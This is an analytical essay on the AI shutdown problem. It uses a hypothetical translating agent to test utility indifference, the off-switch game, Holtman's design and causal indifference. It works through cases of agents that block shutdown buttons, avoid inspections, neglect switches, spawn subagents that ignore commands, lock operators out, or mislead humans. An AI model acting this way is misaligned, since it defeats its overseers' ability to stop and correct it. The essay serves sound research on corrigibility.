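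Tampering with the shutdown button usually takes effort away from an agent's other work. Thornley's third theorem shows that agents with even a little patience will sometimes accept less progress toward their goals now in order to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger sacrifices. This is a problem because patience also helps make an agent useful. An agent that will spend an hour building a glossary to save three hours of translation may also forgo translating five pages to prevent a shutdown that would leave sixty untranslated.

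None of the six conditions concerns the agent's attitude to its own existence, so they apply equally to an agent that prefers to keep running because it values survival and to one that prefers to keep running because of the pages. The correction term avoids the conclusion by making the outcomes with and without a press equally good, so the agent has no preference to act on. Mao's equation only restricts where such a preference can come from.

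### Mao's ban on reasoning about one's own existence

Mao claims more for the attitude than this. His formal argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals so that nobody will change them. He argues that an AI may do this because it values its own continued operation or because it values achieving its goal. Mao acknowledges that attitudinal indifference removes only the first motive. To remove the second, he proposes that training should reward the agent separately for each episode of work, so that it gains nothing from being present in later ones, and should also reward it for helping with its own shutdown or replacement.

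Neither measure would stop the translating agent from blocking its shutdown button. The whole day is a single episode, and the 60 pages are at stake within it. Soares and colleagues proved that any fixed reward for stepping aside will be too small in some situations and too large in others.

Mao's example of an AI that preserves and expands human knowledge shows how much of the problem remains when an AI does not value its own survival. He expects that if this AI valued its survival, it would exaggerate its importance and withhold information that would make it easier to replace. An AI indifferent to its survival would instead be open about its limitations and support a more capable successor. That would be an improvement, but the AI may still resist a shutdown it judges unjustified. People most need an off switch when an AI's judgment is wrong, and in those cases the AI may be convinced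 that the shutdown is unjustified.

To prevent an agent from resisting shutdown, Mao proposes the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint, a rule against treating one's own existence as a variable in planning. He prefers a ban to a desire not to survive because a strong enough consideration can outweigh a desire. He admits nobody has shown that the ban would last in an AI that improves itself.

The ban probably would not work even in an AI that never changes. The translating agent can predict that 95 pages will be finished by evening if somebody cuts the wire from the button, without considering its own existence. Mao concedes that an agent could get around the rule by redescribing its survival, and suggests banning every variable that depends on whether the agent is running, whatever its name. But if the agent has no replacement, the number of pages finished by evening is such a variable, and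 an agent that cannot reason about finished pages cannot plan its work. If it has a perfect replacement, the number of pages does not depend on whether it is running, so the ban does no harm, but the agent had no reason to resist shutdown in the first place.

A workable version might have the agent plan as though it will keep running whatever it does. It would then value leaving the button alone at 100 pages and blocking it at 95, so it would leave the button alone. An agent with the correction term behaves the same way, and this version would have the same odd results, such as waiting for a dictionary that arrives after a near-certain shutdown. An agent that valued its own existence could follow this rule equally well, because it is a rule about how the agent calculates.

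### Would real indifference exclude instrumental value too?

An agent that does not value its own existence can still have a reason to resist shutdown, because being shut down could keep it from achieving its goal. Suppose a courier who does not care whether she lives or dies is carrying medicine to a village. She still has a reason to avoid a bridge that might collapse, because if she falls, the medicine will not arrive. She would lose that reason if a second courier were bringing the same medicine, since the village would then get it without her.

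The translating agent's 60 pages will be translated only if it keeps running, because nobody else will translate them. This dependence comes from the agent's goal and situation, so designers could change it by giving the agent another goal or supplying a replacement. Reducing the value the agent places on its own existence is not an option, because that value is already zero.

We could reasonably call an agent indifferent only if its running has neither final nor instrumental value, but an agent could then gain or lose indifference without changing in any way. Suppose a replacement is ready to finish the whole document, so the agent is indifferent even in this strict sense. If the replacement then crashes, Y falls from 100 to 40 and the agent has a reason to block the button, although its program and its attitude to itself have not changed.

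An agent that starts out placing no value on its own running may also come to value it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses reward with value, and so gives itself credit for a step merely because the step is useful. If this agent's assigned goal is to shut down, it gets credit for each step toward shutting down, and may therefore treat staying on as an end in itself and stay on indefinitely to collect more credit.

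### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad questions whether any of this shows that real agents would resist shutdown. He focuses mainly on agents whose actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He argues that nobody has shown it would be hard to design competent agents that accept shutdown in those circumstances. His replies all depend on how the agent regards people, not on how it regards its own existence.

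One reply is that agents have many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, staying on might help an agent achieve one of its goals without being best for all of them together. To tell whether it is best, we would need to know the agent's other goals and how much weight it gives them.

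Suppose the translating agent also dislikes defying its operators as much as it would dislike losing D pages. Blocking the button is then worth 95 − D, compared with 70 for leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone if D is more than 25. If the document were ten times as long, with 400 pages done by noon and 1,000 by evening, leaving the button alone would be worth 700 and blocking it 995 − D, so D would have to be more than 295. A fixed dislike of defiance therefore keeps the agent from blocking the button only if few enough pages are at stake. However, an agent might give its operators' wishes more weight as the stakes rise, or so much weight that no number of pages could outweigh them.

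Thorstad is right that we can't infer these weights from the convergence argument. That weakens the argument as a prediction of catastrophe. But a designer who needs an agent to accept shutdown has to know that the weights are large enough, and the reply doesn't show that they are.

### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad's objection that an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger applies here too. The off-switch game shows when such evidence gives an agent reason to accept shutdown.

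In the game, a robot is considering an action. Its only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it does not know how much the action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always makes the choice that is best for her, the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks the action could be good or bad for her, it does strictly better by waiting.

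Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the result with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she will refuse, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

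Rob has less reason to ask Alice as it becomes more confident that she would like the hotel. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. If it is certain she would like the hotel, asking gains nothing, and any chance that she will refuse by mistake is a reason not to ask.

Mistakes matter even when Rob is not certain. Neth points out that it might mishear Alice's answer. Suppose that it hears "yes" as "no", or "no" as "yes", with probability e, and always does what it hears. In the example where Rob is confident, asking is then worth

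$$(1-e) \times 0.9 \times 45 - e \times 0.1 \times 5 = 40.5 - 41e$$

This falls below 40 once e is more than about 1.2%, and then Rob would do better to book the hotel even after hearing "no". In the example where Rob is less sure, it should follow the answer it hears until the error rate reaches about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where the human is the one likely to make the mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

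Neth also argues that some agents may not value learning what people want. The usual proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn information down because it could be misleading. An agent that doubts its own ability to update correctly may also turn it down, and Neth thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would have such doubts.

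A difference in knowledge can also give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the game so that the human no longer knows everything the AI knows. Even an AI helping a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

The translating agent is further from the conditions of the game than any of these, because it wants only finished pages and treats a press as a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human whose choice is random, since the choice carries no information about whether the action is good. To give this agent a reason to leave the button alone, a press has to carry information about pages. Suppose the operators press the button only when they have found a fault that would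 ruin all but 20 of the day's pages if the agent kept running. Leaving the button alone is still worth 70, but blocking it is now worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5, so the agent accepts shutdown because it serves its own goal. If the operators press because they no longer want the translation, their reason has no effect on how many pages the agent would finish if it kept running. Blocking is then worth 95 again, and the agent resists.

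### Preferences that depend on being asked

Thorstad's remaining reply is that an agent might prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once somebody asks it to. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it once he tells it to.

Such an agent breaks the last of Thornley's six conditions. To show this, Thorstad adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides whether to tamper with the button. If the agent cares about people's wishes, it will not be indifferent between respecting and defying the request, even if everything that follows is the same. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad answers that they would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe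 and ignore requests to stop. He says that to restore the argument for catastrophic resistance, its supporters would have to show that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

The reply shows that an agent can have a reason to keep running and still stop when asked, but it covers only what the agent does after the request. Solving the shutdown problem also requires that the agent not prevent the request, and an agent that always stops when asked may still learn to prevent it. The translating agent blocks its button in the morning, before anyone has asked it to stop.

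## Can an agent be indifferent to the shutdown button and still value its own existence?

The translating agent resists shutdown to get 60 pages translated, although it places no value on its own running. An agent can also be exactly neutral about its shutdown button and still value its own existence a great deal. The correction term makes a shutdown command worth as much to the agent as no command, whatever its normal utility U_N contains, and U_N may include a large reward for survival.

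### Why the value of survival stays in place

Armstrong's 2010 proposal changes an AI's utility function, u, to make the AI indifferent to one event. Armstrong adds, "We make no further adjustments to u." If u gave the AI 50 units for still existing tomorrow, the changed function gives it the same 50 units.

Soares and colleagues likewise allow any U_N. They describe it as the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, and say that it may contain mistakes and should not be trusted. Their proof that the agent leaves the button alone uses only the expected value of U_N, so it holds whatever U_N rewards. Designers could therefore install the correction term without finding out that U_N rewards survival.

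The versions by Armstrong and by Soares and colleagues differ in what happens after a shutdown command. In the later version, the shutdown utility U_S takes over, and a reward for survival in U_N no longer affects the agent's actions. This works only if U_S contains no such reward. If U_S gave the translating agent 10 units for stopping and 50 for staying on, the agent would stay on, because the correction term adds the same amount to both.

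In Armstrong's version, the agent keeps its original preferences among the worlds in which the shutdown signal gets through. Suppose the signal arrives but the computer takes a minute to power down. An agent with a bonus of 50 for running in the evening values finishing the day at 150 and stopping at noon at 40. The shift in utility adds the same amount to both outcomes, so the gap stays at 110 and the agent has a reason to spend the minute trying to stay on. Armstrong planned for the signal to set off explosives with very high probability, which would leave the AI little chance to act on this preference.

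### An agent that guards itself but not its button

For example, the translating agent might receive 50 extra units if it is still running in the evening, so that a full day is worth 150. If no command comes, there is a 0.2 chance that a burst pipe floods the computer at noon and stops the agent at 40 pages. This accident has nothing to do with the button, and the designers have not counted it as a command. The agent can prevent it by spending part of the morning on a guard, but then it translates 15 fewer pages.

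If no command comes, guarding is worth 150 − 15 = 135 to this agent, and not guarding is worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 40 = 128. Without the bonus, guarding is worth 100 − 15 = 85, and not guarding is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. As before, U_S gives 10 units for stopping properly after a command, and the correction term makes up the rest.

| Agent and choice | No command | Correction term | Command |
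|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 50, guards | **135** | 125 | **135** |
| Bonus of 50, does not guard | 128 | 118 | 128 |
| No bonus, guards | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| No bonus, does not guard | **88** | 78 | **88** |

Only the agent with the bonus guards against the accident. Both agents are exactly neutral about the button, since a command is worth the same as no command in every row. If blocking the button meant losing 5 pages, it would lower the first agent's expected utility from 135 to 130 and the second's from 88 to 83, so neither would do it.

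The agent with the bonus does not satisfy Mao's equation. Its utility is 110 higher if it runs until evening than if the accident stops it at noon, but the number of pages is only 60 higher. The remaining 50 is the final value it places on running, which the correction term has not reduced.

More generally, if the accident has probability q and the bonus is B, the agent guards when

$$q\,(60 + B) > \text{cost of the guard}$$

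With q = 0.2, the left side is 12 without the bonus and 22 with it. An agent that places no final value on survival will therefore still guard against the accident if doing so means losing fewer than 12 pages, because the accident would also make it lose pages.

### What counts as a command?

The same calculation applies if the stoppage is deliberate. Suppose the button is broken, and the 0.2 is the chance that the operators will pull the plug instead. If the designers defined a command as a press of the button, pulling the plug is not a command, and the agent with the bonus will give up 15 pages' worth of work to protect its power supply from the operators. The agent without the bonus will also protect it if that takes less than 12 pages' worth. So an agent can be neutral about the button and still resist every other way of being stopped.

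The definition of the event therefore matters a great deal. Soares and colleagues define it as a set of observations, and the agent has received a command if what it observes belongs to that set. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event by a function that gives the probability that the event happened in each complete history of actions and observations. Under either definition, the designers have to decide in advance how to classify pulling the plug, a spoken order to stop, and the deletion of the agent's files. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, which covers the spoken order but not pulling the plug without a word, since that isn't a request.

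Designers could define a button press more broadly. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) describes a design in which a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent treats the absence of messages as a press. People can then stop the agent by telling the centre to stop sending. Under this definition, some accidents would also count as a press, such as a fault that cuts the connection.

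Suppose the designers of the translating agent also count the burst pipe as a command. Days without a command are then days without a burst pipe, so to the agent with the bonus, not guarding is worth 150 and guarding is still worth 135. It stops guarding, although it values its own running as much as before. But it would now refuse a guard even if using it meant giving up only one page. On a day without a button press, a guard that meant giving up 5 pages would raise the expected output from 88 to 95 pages, and the operators would surely want the agent to use it.

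Designers therefore cannot simply count everything that stops the agent as a command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person who switches a robot off from lightning that does the same. A lightning strike, unlike the person's choice, does not depend on whether the robot's action is good for her, so it makes sense for an agent to protect itself from lightning. It is hard to define a command so that it excludes lightning but covers every way people might reasonably try to stop the agent, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

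What the agent must do after a command is also hard to define. Soares and colleagues note that an agent on a construction site would have to let go of its heavy machinery safely and might also have to take down what it has built, which could require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* gives a more extreme case, in which an agent creates a second agent that takes over all the matter in the universe to prevent the first from being restarted by accident. A mistake in defining either the command or the shutdown could leave designers with an agent that they cannot safely stop.

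### Events close to the command

The agent may also care about events that lead up to a command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version of utility indifference in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the AI expects once it reaches a state where someone can press the button. The AI may still have an incentive to avoid such states.

Suppose the operators of the translating agent can press its button only during a morning inspection, which takes time the agent could use to translate 5 pages. Suppose also that the agent can avoid the inspection by giving up 2 pages. It expects 98 pages if it avoids the inspection and 95 if it doesn't, so it avoids it, and the operators lose their only chance to press the button. The agent is neutral about the press itself and acts only to save 3 pages.

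Holtman shows a similar effect in a simulated car factory. The agent running it earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones until people press a button to stop petrol car production. A correction term makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In one time step, the agent can press the button itself or disable it, and each action changes the number of cars it produces in that step. If each action reduces production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If each increases production by 1%, the agent presses or disables the button, with no preference between the two. Holtman's remedy is to build a button that takes substantial resources to press or disable.

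Because of such cases, a proof that indifference makes an agent safe needs assumptions about what else the agent will do. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can ensure a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. The proof mainly assumes that an agent planning for the case where it receives no shutdown instruction will also keep the human vigilant and able to shut it down. An agent that avoids inspections to save time violates that assumption.

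Armstrong saw a further risk in an AI that rewrites its own utility function. It might keep the adjustment for the chosen event and raise the utility of defecting in worlds where that event never happens. The AI would still be indifferent in the defined sense, but the indifference would no longer serve its purpose.

### Calm behavior at the button as evidence

Someone who watched only the button could not tell the agent with the bonus from the agent without it, because both leave the button alone and both stop when the operators press it. The agent with the bonus has nothing to gain by preventing a shutdown command, so it is not hiding an aversion to shutdown, unlike a language model that has such an aversion and has been trained not to express it.

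*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the behavior designers want in terms of revealed preferences, meaning the preferences an agent's choices show. In its description, the agent never spends resources to change the state of the button, in either direction, but does spend them to get better outcomes within a given state. A preference for survival can affect how the agent spends resources within a state, so a test that offers only chances to change the button's state will miss it.

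A check on the utility function itself could also miss it. Armstrong suggests that people could use a cruder version of the AI's utility function, simple enough for them to understand, to confirm that the AI is still indifferent. They would compare the average utility of worlds where the event went one way with the average for worlds where it went the other way. Both translating agents would pass, because the two averages are equal with or without the bonus.

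A better test would offer the agent a guard against an accident instead of a command. If the agent has to give up 10 pages for the guard, both agents accept it, and if it has to give up 25, neither does. Their choices differ only between 12 and 22 pages, and to find that range the testers have to know how likely the accident is and how many pages the agent would lose to it.

### Does full compensation amount to not caring?

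One could reply that an agent with full compensation doesn't care about shutdown in any sense that matters, because it would not give up even a hundredth of a page to avoid a shutdown command. If caring about something means being willing to give something up for it, it seems odd to insist that this agent minds losing its existence.

The reply is right that the agent has no preference between a command and no command. But an agent can also care about what an event takes away, and the guard shows that this one does, even if caring consists only of making certain choices. The agent gives up 15 pages to protect an afternoon of running, and 50 of the 110 units at stake in that afternoon are unrelated to pages.

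A homeowner with full fire insurance has no reason to pay to prevent a fire. But if the policy does not cover floods, an owner who loves the house will work harder to keep water out than one who sees it only as an investment.

The correction term is larger for the agent that values running. Leaving the accident aside, it is 150 − 10 = 140 for the agent with the bonus and 100 − 10 = 90 for the agent without it. The extra 50 compensates the agent for no longer running. The size of the correction alone does not show whether an agent has the bonus, because an agent without one that expected to finish 150 pages would also need a correction of 140.

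The difference would matter if the compensation failed. Suppose a fault removed it, so that stopping at noon was again worth only the 40 finished pages, and the probability of a shutdown command was 0.5. The agent without the bonus would give up to 30 pages to make a command impossible, and the agent with the bonus would give up to 55. If the designers had removed the value placed on survival instead of compensating for it, the fault could not have restored that value.

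The equations do not show whether such an agent would feel any aversion to shutdown or, if it did, whether the bonus would relieve the feeling or only stop it from affecting the agent's choices. Mao argues that an AI that does not value its own continuation cannot resent its constraints, because it has no drive for them to frustrate. That argument does not apply to the agent with the bonus, which still values its own continuation.

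Mao leaves open whether removing the preference for continued existence could harm an AI that had a morally relevant inner life. He doubts that wanting to continue is essential to wellbeing, and points to Buddhist and Stoic practices whose followers describe a weaker attachment to their own continuation as liberating. Those practices aim to loosen the attachment, whereas utility indifference leaves it unchanged and alters only the utility the agent assigns to a shutdown command.

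## Which agents keep a shutdown mechanism in working order?

An agent's shutdown button can stop working even if the agent never tampers with it. Wires corrode, updates break old code, and a new machine may not be connected to the button. This is why Soares and colleagues made repair one of their conditions of corrigibility.

Suppose the translating agent notices one morning that its shutdown switch, which cuts it off after a shutdown command, is failing. The command would still reach the agent at noon, but nothing, including the agent itself, could then stop it before evening. Repairing the switch would take the agent as long as translating one page. As before, the operators send a command with probability 0.5, and nobody else would finish the document.

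### Why the correction term leads to neglect

Take first the agent with the correction term. As before, U_S is 10 for stopping properly after a command and 0 for carrying on.

| Choice | No command | U_S after a command | Correction term | Total after a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Neglect | **100** | 0 | 100 | **100** |

The agent neglects the switch. After a command, neglect reduces its shutdown utility by 10 but raises the correction term by 11, for a net gain of 1 from the page it saved. A harsher shutdown utility would not help. If carrying on after a command scored −1,000 instead of 0, the correction term for neglect would be 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the total would still be 100.

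Soares and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 6. Let v_N(a) be the normal utility the agent can expect after a first action a if no command comes, and let v_S(a) be the shutdown utility it can expect after a if one does. Suppose that action a is better than action b for the normal goal, and b is better than a for shutting down:

$$v_N(a) - v_N(b) = \varepsilon > 0 \qquad\qquad v_S(b) - v_S(a) = \delta > 0$$

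The theorem says that the agent prefers a, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. It follows directly from Theorem 4, by which only the normal utility expected without a command affects the agent's first action. The correction term shows where the loss goes. Since f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a),

$$f(a) - f(b) = \varepsilon + \delta$$

If a command comes, choosing action *a* lowers the shutdown utility by δ and raises the correction by ε + δ, so the agent gains ε overall. For the failing switch, ε is 1 and δ is 10.

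The trouble comes from the cancelling part of the correction, which removes an expected penalty just as thoroughly as an expected reward.

The agent would also neglect a fault in the wire that carries the command. It would then never observe a command, so its utility would be U_N, and neglect would again score 100, against 99 for repair. The agent would have no preference only if the repair took no time.

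### Subagents that ignore the command

Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent starting a construction project. The agent will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery, and it could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. If this feature takes any extra time or computing power, the agent leaves it out, even if U_S heavily penalizes machines that keep running. The same holds whenever the agent acquires hardware, starts a new process or rewrites its own code.

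After a command, the agent acts on U_S and does whatever it still can to stop the machines. But it wrote the machines' software before the command, when U_S had no influence on its choices. *Human Control* proves that utility indifference works, but the proof assumes that this situation does not arise.

The translating agent could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it hands part of the document to two simpler programs but doesn't make them respond to the shutdown command, because doing so would take as long as translating a hundredth of a page. When the operators send the command at noon, the agent stops, but the two programs keep translating.

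Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached their conclusion partly because of how they modeled the agent. In their model, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the agent's reward function inside the world. An agent that foresees a change to its reward function will usually try to prevent it, because a successor with different goals would be worse at achieving the agent's current ones. Holtman's agent therefore protects its own code, including the part that determines what it does after a button press.

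An agent with a correction term does not protect the equipment it would need after the button is pressed. In one run of the car factory simulation, the agent should switch from petrol cars to electric ones when people press the button, which they do after time step 6. An outside process will permanently disable electric car production at time step 10. The agent could prevent this by building one car fewer at step 3, but because of the correction term, it doesn't. After the press, it builds electric cars for three steps and then produces nothing for the rest of the run.

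### How much should an agent give up for its switch?

A better formula could not remove this neglect while leaving everything else in place. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that builds subagents only if they obey shutdown commands (their fourth requirement) and otherwise maximizes U_N (their fifth). An agent that simply maximized U_N would save the page, however low the result scored on U_S, so an agent that behaves exactly like it until a shutdown command comes must save the page too.

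The agent has to give up some normal utility to keep the switch working, but there should be a limit. Without one, as Soares and colleagues point out, the agent might use valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. Giving up one page is clearly worthwhile if the switch would otherwise fail, but giving up forty would be absurd if that only cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in two million. A designer has to decide how many pages a given gain in reliability is worth, and the correction term sets that number at zero.

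Thorstad leaves repair and preservation out of his definition of the shutdown problem because they are beyond the scope of his discussion. But meeting his requirement that the agent shut down when requested still depends on upkeep. The agent that neglects its switch does nothing to prevent the request, which still arrives at noon, but the agent then fails to shut down.

### Do ordinary agents look after the switch?

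An agent that only counts pages and has no correction term does worse, because it gains from a broken switch. If it repairs the switch, it expects 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 39 = 69 pages. If it leaves the switch broken, it runs until evening whatever the operators do and finishes 100. With a working switch it would expect 70 pages, so it would sacrifice up to 30 pages to break it. It would do this even though it places no value on its own existence, so attitudinal indifference does not prevent sabotage.

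The incentive changes if a replacement takes over after a shutdown and brings the total to Y pages. Repair reduces the total by 1 page in every case, so if p is the probability of a command, the agent repairs the switch only when

$$p\,(Y - 100) > 1$$

With an equally good replacement, Y is 100 and the left side is zero. The agent neglects the switch but has no reason to break it, because sabotage would take time and gain nothing. With p at 0.5, it repairs the switch only if Y is above 102. If the replacement could reach 120 pages, repair would be worth 109. But this agent would also give up pages to cause a shutdown command, as in the earlier example with the same replacement.

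The agent may also repair the switch if shutdown commands protect its work. In the earlier case, the operators send a command only after finding a fault that would ruin all but 20 pages. Repair is then worth 69, and neglect is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

An agent will repair the switch regardless of the operators' reasons only if its goals include human control. Suppose the designers make a working switch worth R pages to the agent. The table shows the result when R is 40.

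| Agent | Repair | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Correction term | 99 | **100** |
| Counts pages, no replacement | 69 | **100** |
| Counts pages, equally good replacement | 99 | **100** |
| Counts pages, values a working switch at 40 | **109** | 100 |

Without a correction term, R must be more than 31 to outweigh the 30 pages the agent expects to lose to commands and the one page it loses to the repair. With a correction term, R only has to be more than 1, provided that the designers put R in U_N. Repair is then worth 99 + R with or without a command. If they put R in U_S, the correction term cancels it.

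### Holtman's design

Holtman's remedy for the car factory adds a penalty to the normal reward. The agent loses 10,000 units at every time step when an agent that switched to the after-button goals could not reach a certain minimum score. Because the penalty is part of the normal reward, it also enters the calculation of what the agent would have earned without a press, and the correction term preserves it. With the penalty, the agent builds one car fewer at step 3 and can still make electric cars to the end of the run. Holtman also proposes a sixth requirement, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for shutdown behavior to be at least minimally successful.

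The minimum partly determines how much the agent should give up. The agent will sacrifice a great deal to stay above the minimum, but nothing to get further above it.

The penalty also affects which subagents the agent builds. In another simulation, the agent can set up a second assembly line for petrol cars under a subagent that either accepts a stop signal or ignores it, at the same cost. The agent has no preference between the two without the penalty, but with it the agent builds the line that it can stop, because every petrol car built after the button press counts against the after-button score.

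If the second line made only petrol engines, the penalty would have no effect, because the after-button reward counts finished cars. For the requirement about subagents, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents would usually build subagents they can stop anyway, since they may later want to give them other work. This seems too weak, because the main agent will stop a subagent only if it has a reason to, and after the button press its reward gives it no reason to stop engine production.

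Holtman also tried a simpler change, giving the agent only 90% of the correction. The agent then built a line that it could stop, but it also began to lobby people to press the button later. The reduced correction gives the agent a small incentive to be able to stop, but also a small incentive to avoid being stopped. For example, if the translating agent's switch works, the full correction is 90, and 90% of it is 81, so a command is worth 10 + 81 = 91 instead of 100. Suppose that blocking the button reduces the agent's output by 1 page and cuts the probability of a command from 0.5 to 0.1. Leaving the button alone is worth 95.5 and blocking it about 98.1, so the agent blocks it.

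Someone might also persuade the agent to abandon the design. Holtman simulated an offer of free petrol cars if the agent removed its correction term. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But Holtman warns against setting this penalty too high. The agent might devote excessive resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter the function.

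The proof that the design works assumes that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged, and that the rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent is running. The proof therefore does not cover a world with an attacker strong enough to rewrite the agent.

### Preparing for a command without influencing it

Taylor (2016), in *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, analyzed a construction that does without a correction term. Imagine a hidden three-sided die, X. With a very small probability it lands on a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same small probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down, but it never sees the die. Its utility function is

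$$U = q\,[X = a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X = b]\,U_S$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. Only the two rare cases count toward the agent's utility. In both, pushing or shielding the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either. But in one case it will have to shut down, so it has a reason to keep its ability to do so.

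*Human Control* calls this causal indifference and gives a version without the die. The agent maximizes

$$E[U_N \mid \text{do(no command)}] + E[U_S \mid \text{do(command)}]$$

"Do" means that the calculation fixes whether the shutdown command is given, regardless of what the agent has done to make it more or less likely. The agent therefore prepares for both cases but ignores its own influence on which one occurs. In this version, U_S is 0 if the agent and any subagents shut down, and −k otherwise.

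Let k be 1,000. If the translating agent repairs its switch, it scores 99 + 0 = 99. If it neglects the switch, it scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. So it repairs the switch, and for the same reason it makes its subagents respond to the command. On a day when the switch works, the agent would score 95 for blocking the button and 100 for leaving it alone, so it still doesn't block the button.

Taylor notes that setting q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. With a penalty of 1,000, the translating agent repairs its switch as long as q is below 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Above that, the case with a command has so little weight that one page is worth more to the agent than the repair.

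The penalty k sets how much work the agent will give up to make shutdown more reliable. If k is 1,000, the agent will give up to 10 pages to remove a 1% chance that it fails to shut down. But choosing k is awkward. The proof in *Human Control* uses a penalty large enough to rule out every plan under which shutdown might fail. On a day worth at most 100 pages, ruling out a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure requires k to be more than 200/0.001 = 200,000. With a penalty that large, the agent would sacrifice the whole day's work to remove that chance. The proof also assumes that some available plan makes shutdown certain, but no real switch is perfectly reliable.

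It also assumes that the agent's best plan leaves the human vigilant, meaning she asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. And it assumes that shutting down would not itself leave her badly off. Causal indifference doesn't ensure either condition. *Human Control* gives an example of a causally indifferent agent that obeys every command but misleads the human so that she doesn't ask for a shutdown.

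Both of Taylor's problems arise because the agent ignores almost everything that is likely to happen. One problem is that it accepts bad bets. Suppose another program offers to translate 10 pages for the agent if the operators try to press the button and it stays up, in return for 1 page of work now. The button almost always works, so the agent will almost certainly lose the page. But the agent counts pages only in the case where the die holds the button up. The operators try to press it in half of those cases, so the agent values the offer at 5 pages and accepts it.

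The other problem is that the agent may keep its switch in perfect order but disable the operators' other means of stopping it. Suppose the operators will pull the plug if the button fails. When the die holds the button up, they do this half the time, so the agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 pages. Locking the machine room reduces its output by 5 pages but stops the operators from pulling the plug, so the agent expects 95 pages and locks the door. In Taylor's own example, the backup is bombs, and the agent manipulates people into not using them. Taylor considered telling people never to use a backup, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

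### Constraints and rankings

A designer can avoid choosing k by making shutdown a constraint. *Human Control* proposes an agent that maximizes its reward but considers only plans in which it is certain to obey a command, the human is certain to be vigilant, and shutting down leaves her no worse off on average than some neutral level. The translating agent could not obey a command if the switch were broken, so it would rule out neglect and choose the best remaining plan, which is to repair the switch and finish 99 pages.

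The proof that this works takes one line, because the constraints restate the property that the design should have. Applying them is difficult because vigilance and harm both depend on what the human really values, which means the agent needs her true utility function. *Human Control* acknowledges that a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have little need for commands. The demand for certainty is also a problem, because if the best available repair leaves the switch 99.9% reliable, no plan meets the constraint, and the rule does not specify what the agent should do.

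Another approach is to rank the agent's goals so that no amount of a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* ranks complying with the shutdown instruction above the task. A finite bonus for compliance would not be enough, just as a fixed dislike of defiance was not, because the value of the work at stake can always grow to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make all compliant plans equally good, so the agent could not tell good work from bad. A ranking avoids both problems because the agent compares plans by compliance first and uses the task to break ties.

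This model covers obeying, blocking and causing shutdown, but not maintenance. The agent makes a single decision, knowing whether the human wants it off. On the morning when the switch is failing, the operators want the agent on, so it complies equally well whether or not it makes the repair. It therefore chooses based on the task and skips the repair, because it can then complete 100 pages instead of 99. If the agent instead ranked plans by its chance of complying at noon, it would repair the switch, but it would also give up all 100 pages for any further increase in that chance, however small.

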